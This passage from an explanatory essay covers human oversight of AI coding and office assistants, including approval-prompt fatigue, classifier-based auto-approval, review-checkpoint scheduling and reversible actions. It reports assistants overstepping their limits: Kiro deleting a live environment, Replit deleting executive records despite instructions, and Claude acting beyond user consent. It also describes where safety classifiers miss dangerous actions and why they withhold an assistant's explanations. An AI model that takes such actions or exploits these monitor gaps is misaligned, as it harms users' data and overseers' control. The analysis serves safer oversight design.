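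Nobody told the assistants about the restrictions, so they discovered each one when a command failed. In most of the extra failures, the assistant ran out of time or gave a wrong answer rather than stopping early. It therefore seems sensible to also state enforced limits in the brief, so that the assistant can plan around them.

### Inherited permissions and the Kiro outage

When an assistant uses its user's account, it inherits all of that user's permissions, including many that the task does not need. This appears to have happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that cites four people familiar with the matter. Engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, to make certain changes. Kiro decided to delete and recreate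 the environment it was working in, which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. AWS had given Kiro the same permissions as its operator, and Kiro could act without the second approval that AWS would normally require. The Financial Times also reported an incident involving another assistant, Amazon Q Developer.

Amazon rejected this account in a blog post, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026). It attributed the interruption to user error in the form of a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. According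 to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

The two accounts disagree about blame but are compatible on how the deletion happened. An engineer had too much access, and the assistant could use it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an employer gives an engineer broad permissions partly because it trusts her not to fix a problem by deleting a live system, and an assistant inherits those permissions without her judgement.

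Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review, so a second person must now agree before anyone gets access to live systems. It is less clear whether Kiro's default prompt could have prevented the outage. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the assistant resolve an issue without intervention, which suggests that nobody was reading prompts. Even if someone had been, the evidence on how people answer prompts gives little reason to expect that this would have prevented the outage.

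### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users accepted 93% of them, and by August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. By June, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

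Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Measuring their attention requires showing them a command they should refuse.

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

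Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused a dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a model called a classifier allows or blocks each action in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The rate at which auto mode blocked them did not change with session length.

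Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. The other two cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A second check by a person who approves prompts out of habit therefore adds almost no protection.

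### How far the evidence goes

The testers had little reason to care, because they were not working on their own projects and could not lose any data by approving a command. The manager might read a prompt about her own customers more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Even if real users refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still let about 59% through.

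The decline over a session is less certain. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who worked fast and read little from the start. Still, Bainbridge's account of vigilance would predict a decline.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

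This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved steps by hand may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking.

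Anthropic was assessing its own product, using measures and dangerous commands it chose itself, and it has a commercial interest in longer runs with fewer interruptions. The result may still be correct, and the difference in the experiment is too large for minor choices to explain, but the exact figures need independent confirmation.

The classifier also missed 11% of the commands. If an assistant attempted ten such commands over a year, and the classifier had an independent 89% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one got through would be about 69%. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

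### How automatic approval works

As Anthropic described the design in March, auto mode sends only some actions to the classifier. The assistant can read files and search text without a check because these actions change nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, since the user can review the edits later. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and calls to other services, unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them. Auto mode ignores very broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands run unchecked.

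The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers that action again and reasons through the decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At those rates, a run with 200 harmless actions would be needlessly interrupted about 17 times with the first stage alone and about once with both.

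The classifier sees the user's messages and the assistant's actions, but not the assistant's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the assistant can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. The classifier decides whether the user authorised each action, and treats anything the assistant chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an assistant to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program), and it tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

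The classifier also goes wrong most often when judging consent. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and it let about nine (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse than manual approval for people who read every prompt carefully.

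When the classifier blocks an action, it returns a reason, and Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a research system that also rolls back the blocked command. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is available to ask, as in a scheduled job, the program stops. These limits prevent an assistant from trying variations until one gets through.

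Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026 (Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, except in a set-up designed to comply with US health-privacy law, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Automatic approval has spread from programmers to people who use Claude for documents and email, but Anthropic's published data cover only Claude Code.

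### A comparable product and outside tests

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a separate model answers requests to leave the isolated workspace. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this changes only the reviewer, not the limits of the workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the workspace and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in 4 cases and asked the user in 3. With manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

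The reviewing model thus approved about 99% of requests, slightly more than the 97% that people approve in Claude Code. Approval rates do not show whether a reviewer refuses the right requests, which is what matters. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases of overstepping, Auto-review refused 90.3%. Auto mode's figure is close, at 89%, but the two companies used different cases, so the results do not show which product is safer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and does not cover what the assistant does inside the workspace.

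Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently stress-tested auto mode in April in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the test found a miss rate of 81% across 128 ambiguous server-administration scenarios, and that many risky changes never reached the classifier. Anthropic has changed auto mode since then, and a stress test does not represent ordinary work. But users often write ambiguous requests, whereas Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so the 89% is probably too optimistic for a vague request like the manager's original one.

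The classifier also gives little protection against a user's own mistakes. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode from inside Claude Code, because Anthropic has not released its source code. When the instruction to take an action was in the user's message, auto mode allowed the action in every case tested. This is mostly how it should work, since users need to be able to get what they ask for. But if the manager mistakenly wrote "treat records with the same email address as duplicates", the classifier would have no basis for blocking the resulting actions, because she had explicitly asked for them.

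Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the classifier. Simon Willison, a programmer, wrote on his blog the day after Anthropic's announcement that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He pointed to the missed 11% and said he would rather find a way to run assistants without the data or tools that could cause harm. Enforced limits are the best protection against missed actions, because an assistant that can't reach the billing tables can't damage them when a classifier makes a mistake.

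### Which actions to ask about

Suppose a larger database project produces 200 approval prompts and the manager spends 10 seconds on each. That takes about 33 minutes, spread over the whole run. If only five of the actions could do serious harm, she could spend two minutes on each of those and finish in 10 minutes. She would save about 23 minutes and give each serious action twelve times as much attention.

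The attention matters more than the time. The earlier rule for questions, that asking is better when *q* × *L* is greater than *k*, assumed that the user's answer would settle the matter. An approval prompt helps only if she notices the problem. If *r* is the probability that she does, the prompt is worth its cost when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the batch of 300 emails contains a fault, and that the repairs and apologies would take 180 minutes. If the manager spends two minutes studying the text and the recipients, and would catch a fault nine times in ten, the approval prompt saves her 0.05 × 0.9 × 180 = 8.1 minutes on average. If the prompt comes after 50 others and she would catch a fault only one time in twenty, it saves her an average of 27 seconds. Every trivial prompt lowers *r*, her chance of catching a fault, for the serious prompts that follow, and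 nobody sees this effect when they consider each prompt separately.

A practical rule is to block whatever the task does not need, to let the assistant freely do things that the user can undo cheaply and that would do little harm in the meantime, and to ask about the rest. If nobody is sure whether an action is reversible, it is safer to treat it as irreversible. For the manager, the rule might work out like this:

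| Kind of action | Example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data that the task needs | Search customer records for duplicates | Allows it |
| Reversible, with little harm | Merge records in a copy of the database | Allows it and keeps a record |
| Reversible, but harmful until someone notices | Replace the live customer table with the cleaned copy | Asks once, with the number of changes and some examples |
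| Compensable | Send a customer a small voucher as an apology | Allows it up to a total set by the manager, then asks |
| Irreversible and necessary | Send the 300 emails | Asks once for the whole batch, showing the text and the recipients |
| Severe and unnecessary | Delete backups, change invoices, extend its own permissions | Blocks it |

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for companies that build assistants, sorts actions in a similar way. Reading needs no approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. AWS warns that if every action is sent to a person for approval, people approve without checking. If the manager had to approve each merge as a low-risk change, she would soon be approving merges without reading them. The assistant can avoid that problem by doing the merges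 in a copy and asking her once before the copy goes live.

AWS also wants fixed rules to decide which actions need approval, because malicious text could cause a model to misclassify a dangerous action as safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a model for part of that decision, since fixed rules can't account for what a user meant. The approaches work well together because fixed rules can cover the few disastrous actions, while a classifier can handle the many cases that nobody listed.

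Whoever approves an action also needs to see enough to judge it, including its possible consequences. For the emails, the manager should see the text, the number of recipients and a few of their records. AWS recommends blocking the action if nobody answers in time. It also allows a user to approve a kind of action once and let later ones through, as long as the approval covers a specific command or resource and the user can withdraw it.

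### Approved steps and unauthorised outcomes

People may carefully approve each action and still not control the result. Huang argues that users authorise a task, software checks individual operations, and harm appears in the outcome, which nobody has approved. A log could list 47 approvals without showing where the steps were leading. Huang's examples include the Kiro outage and the case of an entrepreneur who wrote his limits in capital letters. On the ninth day, the coding assistant Replit still deleted 1,206 records of company executives.

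These examples only partly support the argument. If Kiro deleted the environment in one operation, as the reports suggest, a well-placed prompt or a narrower credential could have stopped it. The manager's project supports the argument better. A classifier like auto mode's would probably have allowed all 40 merges, because her request covered merging duplicates. It would have received that request and the merge commands, but not the customer records that the database returned, so it could not have detected that any pair was a married couple. It would probably have allowed the 300 emails too, since she had asked for them. Each step was authorised to some degree, but she had never agreed to merge the records of 40 couples and tell them about it.

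One response is to tie permissions more closely to the task. Huang describes a Google DeepMind proposal in which an assistant that hands part of a job to another passes on only the authority that part needs. The proposal also recommends against delegating a task unless software can verify its outcome. Huang concludes that a request without a formally specified outcome gives the assistant a licence rather than a task. By that standard, most everyday requests are licences. The manager can specify that the courier's software must accept every address, but she can't write a formal test for whether two people named Carter are the same customer.

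She can, however, limit the total. Her mail account could require a new approval after every 20 messages, and the database could stop accepting merges after the first ten. A cap works even when every single action looks reasonable, because nobody has to understand what went wrong for it to take effect. It is also crude, since it interrupts good work as well as bad, and the first ten merges might not include a married couple. But with a limit of 20 emails, 20 customers would have been puzzled while she was at lunch, instead of 300.

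## Placing review points during the work

A review point is a planned pause at which the manager checks what the assistant has done so far and can change its course. She can choose a useful moment for it in advance, whereas a cap on emails stops the assistant after the twentieth message, regardless of where the work stands. An approval prompt differs from a review point because it covers the next action rather than the work already done.

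If she had a single review point at the end, she would discover the bad matching rule only after 40 minutes, and the assistant would have to redo nearly everything that depended on it. Checking after every step would take half an hour (60 checks at 30 seconds each), and approval fatigue would make the later checks less useful than the first. Some number of checks in between should save more time than it takes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou and colleagues worked out how to find that number, starting from how people look for an assistant's mistakes.

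### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

The eight interviewees had each supervised five tasks, including planning a trip, filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. They checked every step of the first task, but checked the other four only at the end. Seven of the eight disliked checking at the end. Six said that even though they could take over during a run, they were unsure when to look.

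Most participants handled errors the same way. They first compared the final screen with what they had expected (confirm). If something was wrong, they skimmed the whole history, then went through it from the beginning until they found the first bad step (diagnose). They told the assistant how to fix that step (correct) and waited while it repeated the work from there (redo). All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

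Finding a mistake and redoing the affected work takes longer when checks are further apart. A user who last looked 30 steps ago may have to search all 30, and the assistant may have to repeat most of them. An extra check always takes a little time, but it limits how many steps may need to be searched and repeated.

Some people departed from the pattern. Two who knew the cooking game Overcooked well skipped straight to where a problem was likely. In two of the document trials, people fixed the errors by hand because the errors were small and unlikely to affect later steps. In five trials, people missed an error.

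### The expected time of a schedule

The model needs four inputs: the chance that the assistant gets each step right, the time the user takes to confirm the work at a check (*C*), the time to inspect one step during diagnosis (*D*), and the time the assistant takes to redo one step (*R*). All four can differ from step to step, but the formula is easier to read if the three times are constant.

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. Let *V*(*j*) be the expected time still to come once she has confirmed step *j*, provided she places all later checks as well as possible. The expected time from step *i* to the end of the task is then

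*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *D* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)].

The first term is the time the check itself takes, which is always included. *P* is the chance that every step since the last check is right, in which case only the time after step *j* remains. The sum covers the cases where a step is wrong, and *F*(*m*) is the chance that the first error is at step *m*, for each *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. In that case she inspects every step from the last check up to the error, the assistant redoes every step from the error up to *j*, and she continues from step *m* − 1, the last one she knows to be right.

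Each value of *V* depends on the values for later steps, so the program works backwards. *V* is zero after the final step and its check, because nothing remains. The program then works out *V* for a user who has confirmed everything except the last step, then everything except the last two, and so on back to the start. For each starting point, it tries every possible position for the next check and keeps the one that gives the lowest *V*. If the plan changes halfway, it repeats the calculation for the remaining steps.

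Zhou and colleagues leave out the time the user spends explaining corrections, because she has to correct the same errors under any schedule. They also assume that the assistant never fixes its own mistakes and that a user who checks always notices an error. Both assumptions probably make checks look more valuable than they are.

### A two-step example

This example applies the paper's formula to a task of two steps, each with an 85% chance of success, where *C*, *D* and *R* all equal 1. The example and its arithmetic are not in the paper. The totals leave out the first attempt at both steps, which takes the same time under any schedule.

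The calculation starts with the second step, when the first is already confirmed. The user pays 1 for the check. With a 15% chance the step is wrong, and she then pays 1 to diagnose it and 1 to redo it, and is back where she was:

*V*(1) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *V*(1)), so *V*(1) = 1.3 / 0.85 ≈ 1.53.

If she checks after each step, the first step costs the same as the second, and the total is 2 × 1.53 ≈ 3.06.

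With one check at the end, there are two ways to fail. With a 15% chance the first step is wrong, so she inspects one step, the assistant redoes two, and she starts again. With a chance of 0.85 × 0.15 = 12.75%, the first step is right and the second wrong. She then inspects two steps, the assistant redoes one, and she continues from step 1. Writing *V*(0) for the total gives

*V*(0) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 2 + *V*(0)) + 0.1275 × (2 + 1 + 1.53), so *V*(0) ≈ 2.39.

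At 85%, then, the single check is cheaper. Repeating the calculation for other chances of success gives:

| Chance that each step is right | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 85% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The two schedules have the same total when *p*² + *p* = 1, at about 62%. Below that, checking each step has the lower total. Adding one unit for each correction would raise both totals at 85% by 0.35, so correction time can be left out of the comparison.

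On longer tasks, the best schedule often falls between checking every step and checking only at the end. One of the paper's examples has five steps with success chances of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every cost again equal to 1. Working backwards through the formula puts the first check after step 2 and the next at the end, for an expected cost of about 7.5 units, compared with about 9.7 for a single check at the end and about 9.0 for a check after every step. The early check helps because the first two steps are the least reliable and all the later steps depend on them. If it finds an error in step 2, the best place for the next check moves to just after step 3.

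The best number of checks depends heavily on how reliable the assistant is. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the assistant got 70% or fewer of the steps right. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check was left.

### The test with 48 people

They then tested the model's schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised an assistant as it shopped from a list (8 steps), edited an image (12 steps) and played Overcooked (16 steps). Participants did each kind of task twice with different content, once with a single check at the end and once with the model's schedule of checks.

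Intermediate checks cut the average time for a task by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 people (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred to check at the end and two had no preference. 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

The time saved by intermediate checks depended heavily on where the error occurred. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. With a late error, most of the extra checks had only confirmed good work.

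The researchers simulated the assistant and planted its errors, and each task had a clear right answer, which the manager's project lacks. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed for the three tasks, about a third of real runs would contain none. Extra checks would only add time to those runs, so the average saving in practice would probably be smaller.

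The experiment also did not show that the formula places checks better than common sense would, because the only alternative tested was a single check at the end. In computer simulations, the researchers' schedules did only slightly better than random checks made at the best rate. When steps are much alike, a roughly sensible number of checks seems to achieve most of the benefit.

The model accounts only for time, most of which participants spent waiting for the assistant. Execution by the assistant took up 78% of the average trial, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. Intermediate checks reduced diagnosis time by 17%, which was only about 4 of the 36 seconds saved, and they increased the total time spent on confirmation. Nearly all the savings came from redoing fewer steps. Those savings matter to someone who sits and watches, as the participants did. A manager who is away at lunch loses little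 if the assistant spends ten extra minutes repeating its work, but she has to return to her desk for each review point.

### Before a step that cannot be undone

In the experiment, the worst that could happen was having to redo a step. But in the database project the assistant also sends 300 emails, and under the model a fairly long stretch of reliable work could get a single check, after the emails have gone out. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that future systems require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the assistant seems.

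A small change to the two-step example shows how much damage justifies such a check. Suppose the first step prepares the customer records and the second sends the emails. If the manager discovers an error in the records only after the emails have gone, it costs her an extra *X* units of repairs and apologies. A check between the two steps is then worth its cost when

*X* > (*p*² + *p* − 1) / (1 − *p*).

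For the check to be justified, *X* has to exceed about 3.8 units at 85% success per step and about 97 units at 99%. If a unit is one minute, the three hours of repairs and apologies in the manager's case justify the check even at 99%.

Before the batch goes out, the manager should check the database changes that the emails describe as well as the emails themselves. The text may be perfect and the list of recipients may match the database exactly, while the database itself contains 40 bad merges. If she finds a bad merge at this point, she can reverse it before customers hear about it.

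*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses the same placement in a test of AI supervisors, which watch another assistant do simulated back-office work. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor receives the task, the steps so far and the pending action, and must either let the action proceed or replace it with another. It can intervene only once in a run. Letting a mistake through counts against it, and so does breaking a run that would have succeeded. Human reviewers should be judged the same way, because a reviewer who stops every batch of emails also blocks the good ones.

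### Changes of phase and changed assumptions

Work is usually easier to judge at the end of a step than partway through it. Halfway through the merging, the manager would see a table with only some of the duplicates removed, and she could hardly tell mistakes from unfinished work. When the merging is complete, she can review the whole list of merged pairs. Petridis and colleagues propose check-ins at milestones of this kind, such as the outline of a literature review, and suggest that the assistant and the user agree on them before the project starts. They add that check-ins should be infrequent and take little effort, because the people they studied wanted a lot of control without having to manage the system constantly.

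The formula can accommodate phases because it allows confirmation time to vary. If checks are quicker at the end of a phase, the formula will tend to place them there. It can also account for a phase that is riskier than the rest. In one 16-step simulation, Zhou and colleagues gave four steps in the middle a 75% chance of success and the others 90% or 95%, and the checks were clustered around those four steps.

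A changed assumption is harder to plan for because nobody knows when it will happen. Suppose the manager has agreed to match records by email address, and the assistant comes across the couples who share one. It should stop there, even if the next planned review is 20 steps away. Petridis and colleagues also want the system to check in when it meets an ambiguity. In their example, it finds highly relevant papers that have not been published yet and does not know whether to include them. While it waits for an answer, it could draft the literature review both with and without them.

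Some wrong or missing assumptions need to be caught earlier than others, depending on what they concern. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 tasks that were each missing one piece of information. They gave the assistant that information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally takes when nothing is missing. Each model tried each task three times, and they measured how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

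On one of the three sets of tasks, the models succeeded 80% of the time with full instructions and 40% of the time when the goal was unclear. Clarifying the goal 10% of the way through the run restored the rate to 78%. Clarifying it at 30% raised the rate to only 50%, and by 70% it did not help. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. It raised the success rate from 33% to 46% when given at the 10% mark and to 36% when given halfway through, but lowered it to 25% when given at the 90% mark. A plausible reason for the drop is that the models started to revise finished work and ran out of steps, though the experiment did not establish this.

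Each curve is based on only 5 to 28 combinations of model and task, and the tasks in this set took only 6 to 20 actions. The information was also supplied automatically, so no user had to notice that it was missing. On coding tasks, supplying a missing rule was still useful at the 90% mark, with a success rate of 68% compared with 56% without it. The manager's definition of a duplicate is also a missing rule, so correcting it late in the run could still help, provided the assistant had not yet sent the emails.

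An early review of the goal still seems well worth having, and it takes little time. In a 60-step run of 40 minutes, the 10% mark comes at step 6, about four minutes in, so the manager could wait for it before going to lunch. She should not rely on the assistant to ask about the goal by then. When Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions freely, Gemini 3 Flash never did. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming on average 50% of the way through.

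### What users of OpenClaw report

People who use an assistant in daily life seem to like checks during a run less than the participants in the experiment did. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. They used a language model to sort 73,093 first-person posts from January to April 2026 by what mattered to the writer, which part of the system it concerned, and whether the writer got it.

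The researchers concluded that checks worked before or after a run, but not during it. Satisfied users had set limits beforehand or looked over the result afterwards. One had a single rule, "nothing sends without a human", and left everything else to the assistant. Dissatisfied users described requests that interrupted the work. One complained that the assistant kept asking for permission to do what he had just told it to do. Another ran it on a machine without a screen, where the approval requests never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step.

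Ma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. A gate is a limit that the user sets once and that holds without her attention, a record lets her check the run afterwards, and a request needs her answer while the assistant is working. In their account, requests wore users out, while gates and records took little effort. Only 29% of posts that mentioned the effort of supervision described the writer as getting what mattered to them.

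The evidence for a contrast between review points at the edges of a task and those inside it is weaker than the size of the collection suggests, because it comes from one researcher's reading of 40 excerpts about seeing and approving the assistant's work. The posts are from early adopters, and one person may have written many of them. The larger count also complicates the contrast. Of all the posts about approval gates and moments for stepping in, 68% described the writer as getting what mattered, compared with 55% of posts overall, so OpenClaw users evidently did not object to being asked in itself.

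Much of the apparent conflict with Zhou and colleagues arises because participants in the experiment sat in front of the screen for about four minutes per task with nothing else to do, so they saw each check at once. They also had a new question to answer each time, which was whether the latest steps were right. The checks therefore avoided both of the things that Ma and colleagues argue make a request burdensome: reopening a decision the user has already made and arriving where she can't answer it.

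There is also a real disagreement, because the model leaves out the time spent waiting for a user who is away. In the five-step example, the best schedule needs about 3.3 checks on average, while checking only at the end needs about 2.3, since every error forces another check. The extra check saves 2.2 units of time, so the best schedule is no faster than checking only at the end if the assistant has to wait more than about 2.2 units for the user at each check. If a unit is one minute, even a three-minute wait at each check removes the benefit.

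When someone plans to leave during a run, it therefore makes sense to move reviews to times when they are present anyway. The manager can review the matching rule and a few sample pairs before lunch, and have the assistant hold the emails until she approves them. While she is away, the assistant can finish the merges and the addresses in a copy of the database and draft the emails. She reviews all of it when she returns. This review technically falls in the middle of the run, but to her it feels like the end of one run and the beginning of another. Urgent questions that come up while she is away should go to her phone.

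### How often experts still step in

Even OpenAI's own researchers still intervene in many of the longer tasks they give AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The hours are again estimates of human working time, and a model judged whether each task succeeded.

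OpenAI's report does not define an intervention, which could be a planned review, an answer to the assistant's question or the correction of a serious mistake. The figure also does not show how many of these tasks would have succeeded if the researcher had not intervened. The company concludes that its assistants still need significant steering, especially as tasks become more complex. The figure does at least suggest that someone who delegates half a day's work should expect to be involved again before it is finished.

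Assistants need help less often than they used to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November estimated that the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that assistants completed on their own rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, while the share for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company acknowledged that some of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

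The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Assistants succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A researcher therefore has good reason to leave an assistant alone for hours while it monitors training, but to check on one writing code for those systems soon after it starts.

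## Keeping the work reversible

When a review finds a mistake, the manager needs a way to fix it. The formula for scheduling checks assumes that the assistant can always return to the last good step, so a mistake loses only time. The assistant can undo merges in a copy of the database, but it can't unsend the emails, and it may not be able to restore the live database after a week, when the firm overwrites its last good backup.

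### Three classes of action

An action is reversible if the user can fully undo its effects at small cost. It is compensable if she can't undo it but can partly make good the harm with a further action, such as a refund or a correction. It is irreversible if she can do neither. The same kind of work can involve all three:

| | Reversible | Compensable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Edit a document that has a version history | Overwrite a report that someone can retype from a printout | Overwrite the only copy of a photograph |
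| Databases | Merge two records after saving both originals | Delete this morning's orders, which staff can re-enter from emails | Delete orders of which no other record exists |
| Money | Prepare a payment without submitting it | Charge a customer twice, then refund one charge | Pay a fraudster who has already withdrawn the money |
| Messages | Save a draft | Send the wrong delivery date, then a correction | Reveal a surprise gift to the person it is for |
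| Disclosed information | Share a file, then withdraw access before anyone opens it | Leak a password, then replace it | Publish a customer's medical history |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the previous state in full, the user must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The manager doesn't meet the second condition if only the hosting company can restore her backup, and she can't meet the third once customers have read their emails, however good the backup is.

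Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, adding one for actions that change nothing and one for changes that only another person, an outside process or unlimited effort could reverse. They labelled 536 tools that assistants can use. Of these, 203 change something, and they marked 115 of those as irreversible. They count any deliberate message to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it later.

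These labels are drafts, and the sorting is hard. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Some ratings differed because of assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which a tool's name does not show.

### How the setting changes the class

Deleting a file is reversible only if a recent backup exists, but the assistant issues the same command either way. Closing a browser tab can also be irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi closed a tab containing unsaved text and then reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. If the web page had saved every keystroke, the text always came back. They automated the browsers in different ways, so the browser itself may not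 explain the difference. Still, an assistant that treats closing a tab as harmless will sometimes destroy a user's work.

The class can also change over time. According to Replit's *Production Databases*, a guide for people who build apps with the company's coding assistant, a user who removes a live database can get it back for seven days, after which it is gone. The user therefore has to notice the problem and ask for help within that time.

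The manager needs to keep a backup for longer than it might take someone to notice a mistake. A customer who orders twice a year may not find out for months that his record has disappeared. Keeping daily backups of everything for a year could be expensive, but she can keep one copy from just before each run, along with the list of merges.

### Ways to undo, and what they miss

Version control stores every saved version of a set of files, so the user can compare versions and reverse a single change. It does not cover files outside the set or changes made between saves. Git, the version control program most programmers use, has a command for undoing a saved version. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this command usually restored everything they measured. When a user was halfway through combining two lines of work, however, it restored the files but lost Git's record of the unfinished combination.

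A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment. It includes changes that nobody thought to record, but restoring it also discards good work done since. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots of an app's files, settings and database, along with the user's conversation with the assistant. By default, restoring a snapshot leaves the database unchanged. The user must tick a box to restore the test database and use a separate procedure for the live one. Someone who restores a snapshot and sees the app working again could easily assume that the data has been restored too.

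Recoverable deletion moves an item to a bin, or hides it, for a fixed period. It doesn't help if the assistant overwrites an item instead of deleting it. For example, if the assistant replaces Peter Lindqvist's address with a wrong one, the old address never goes to the bin.

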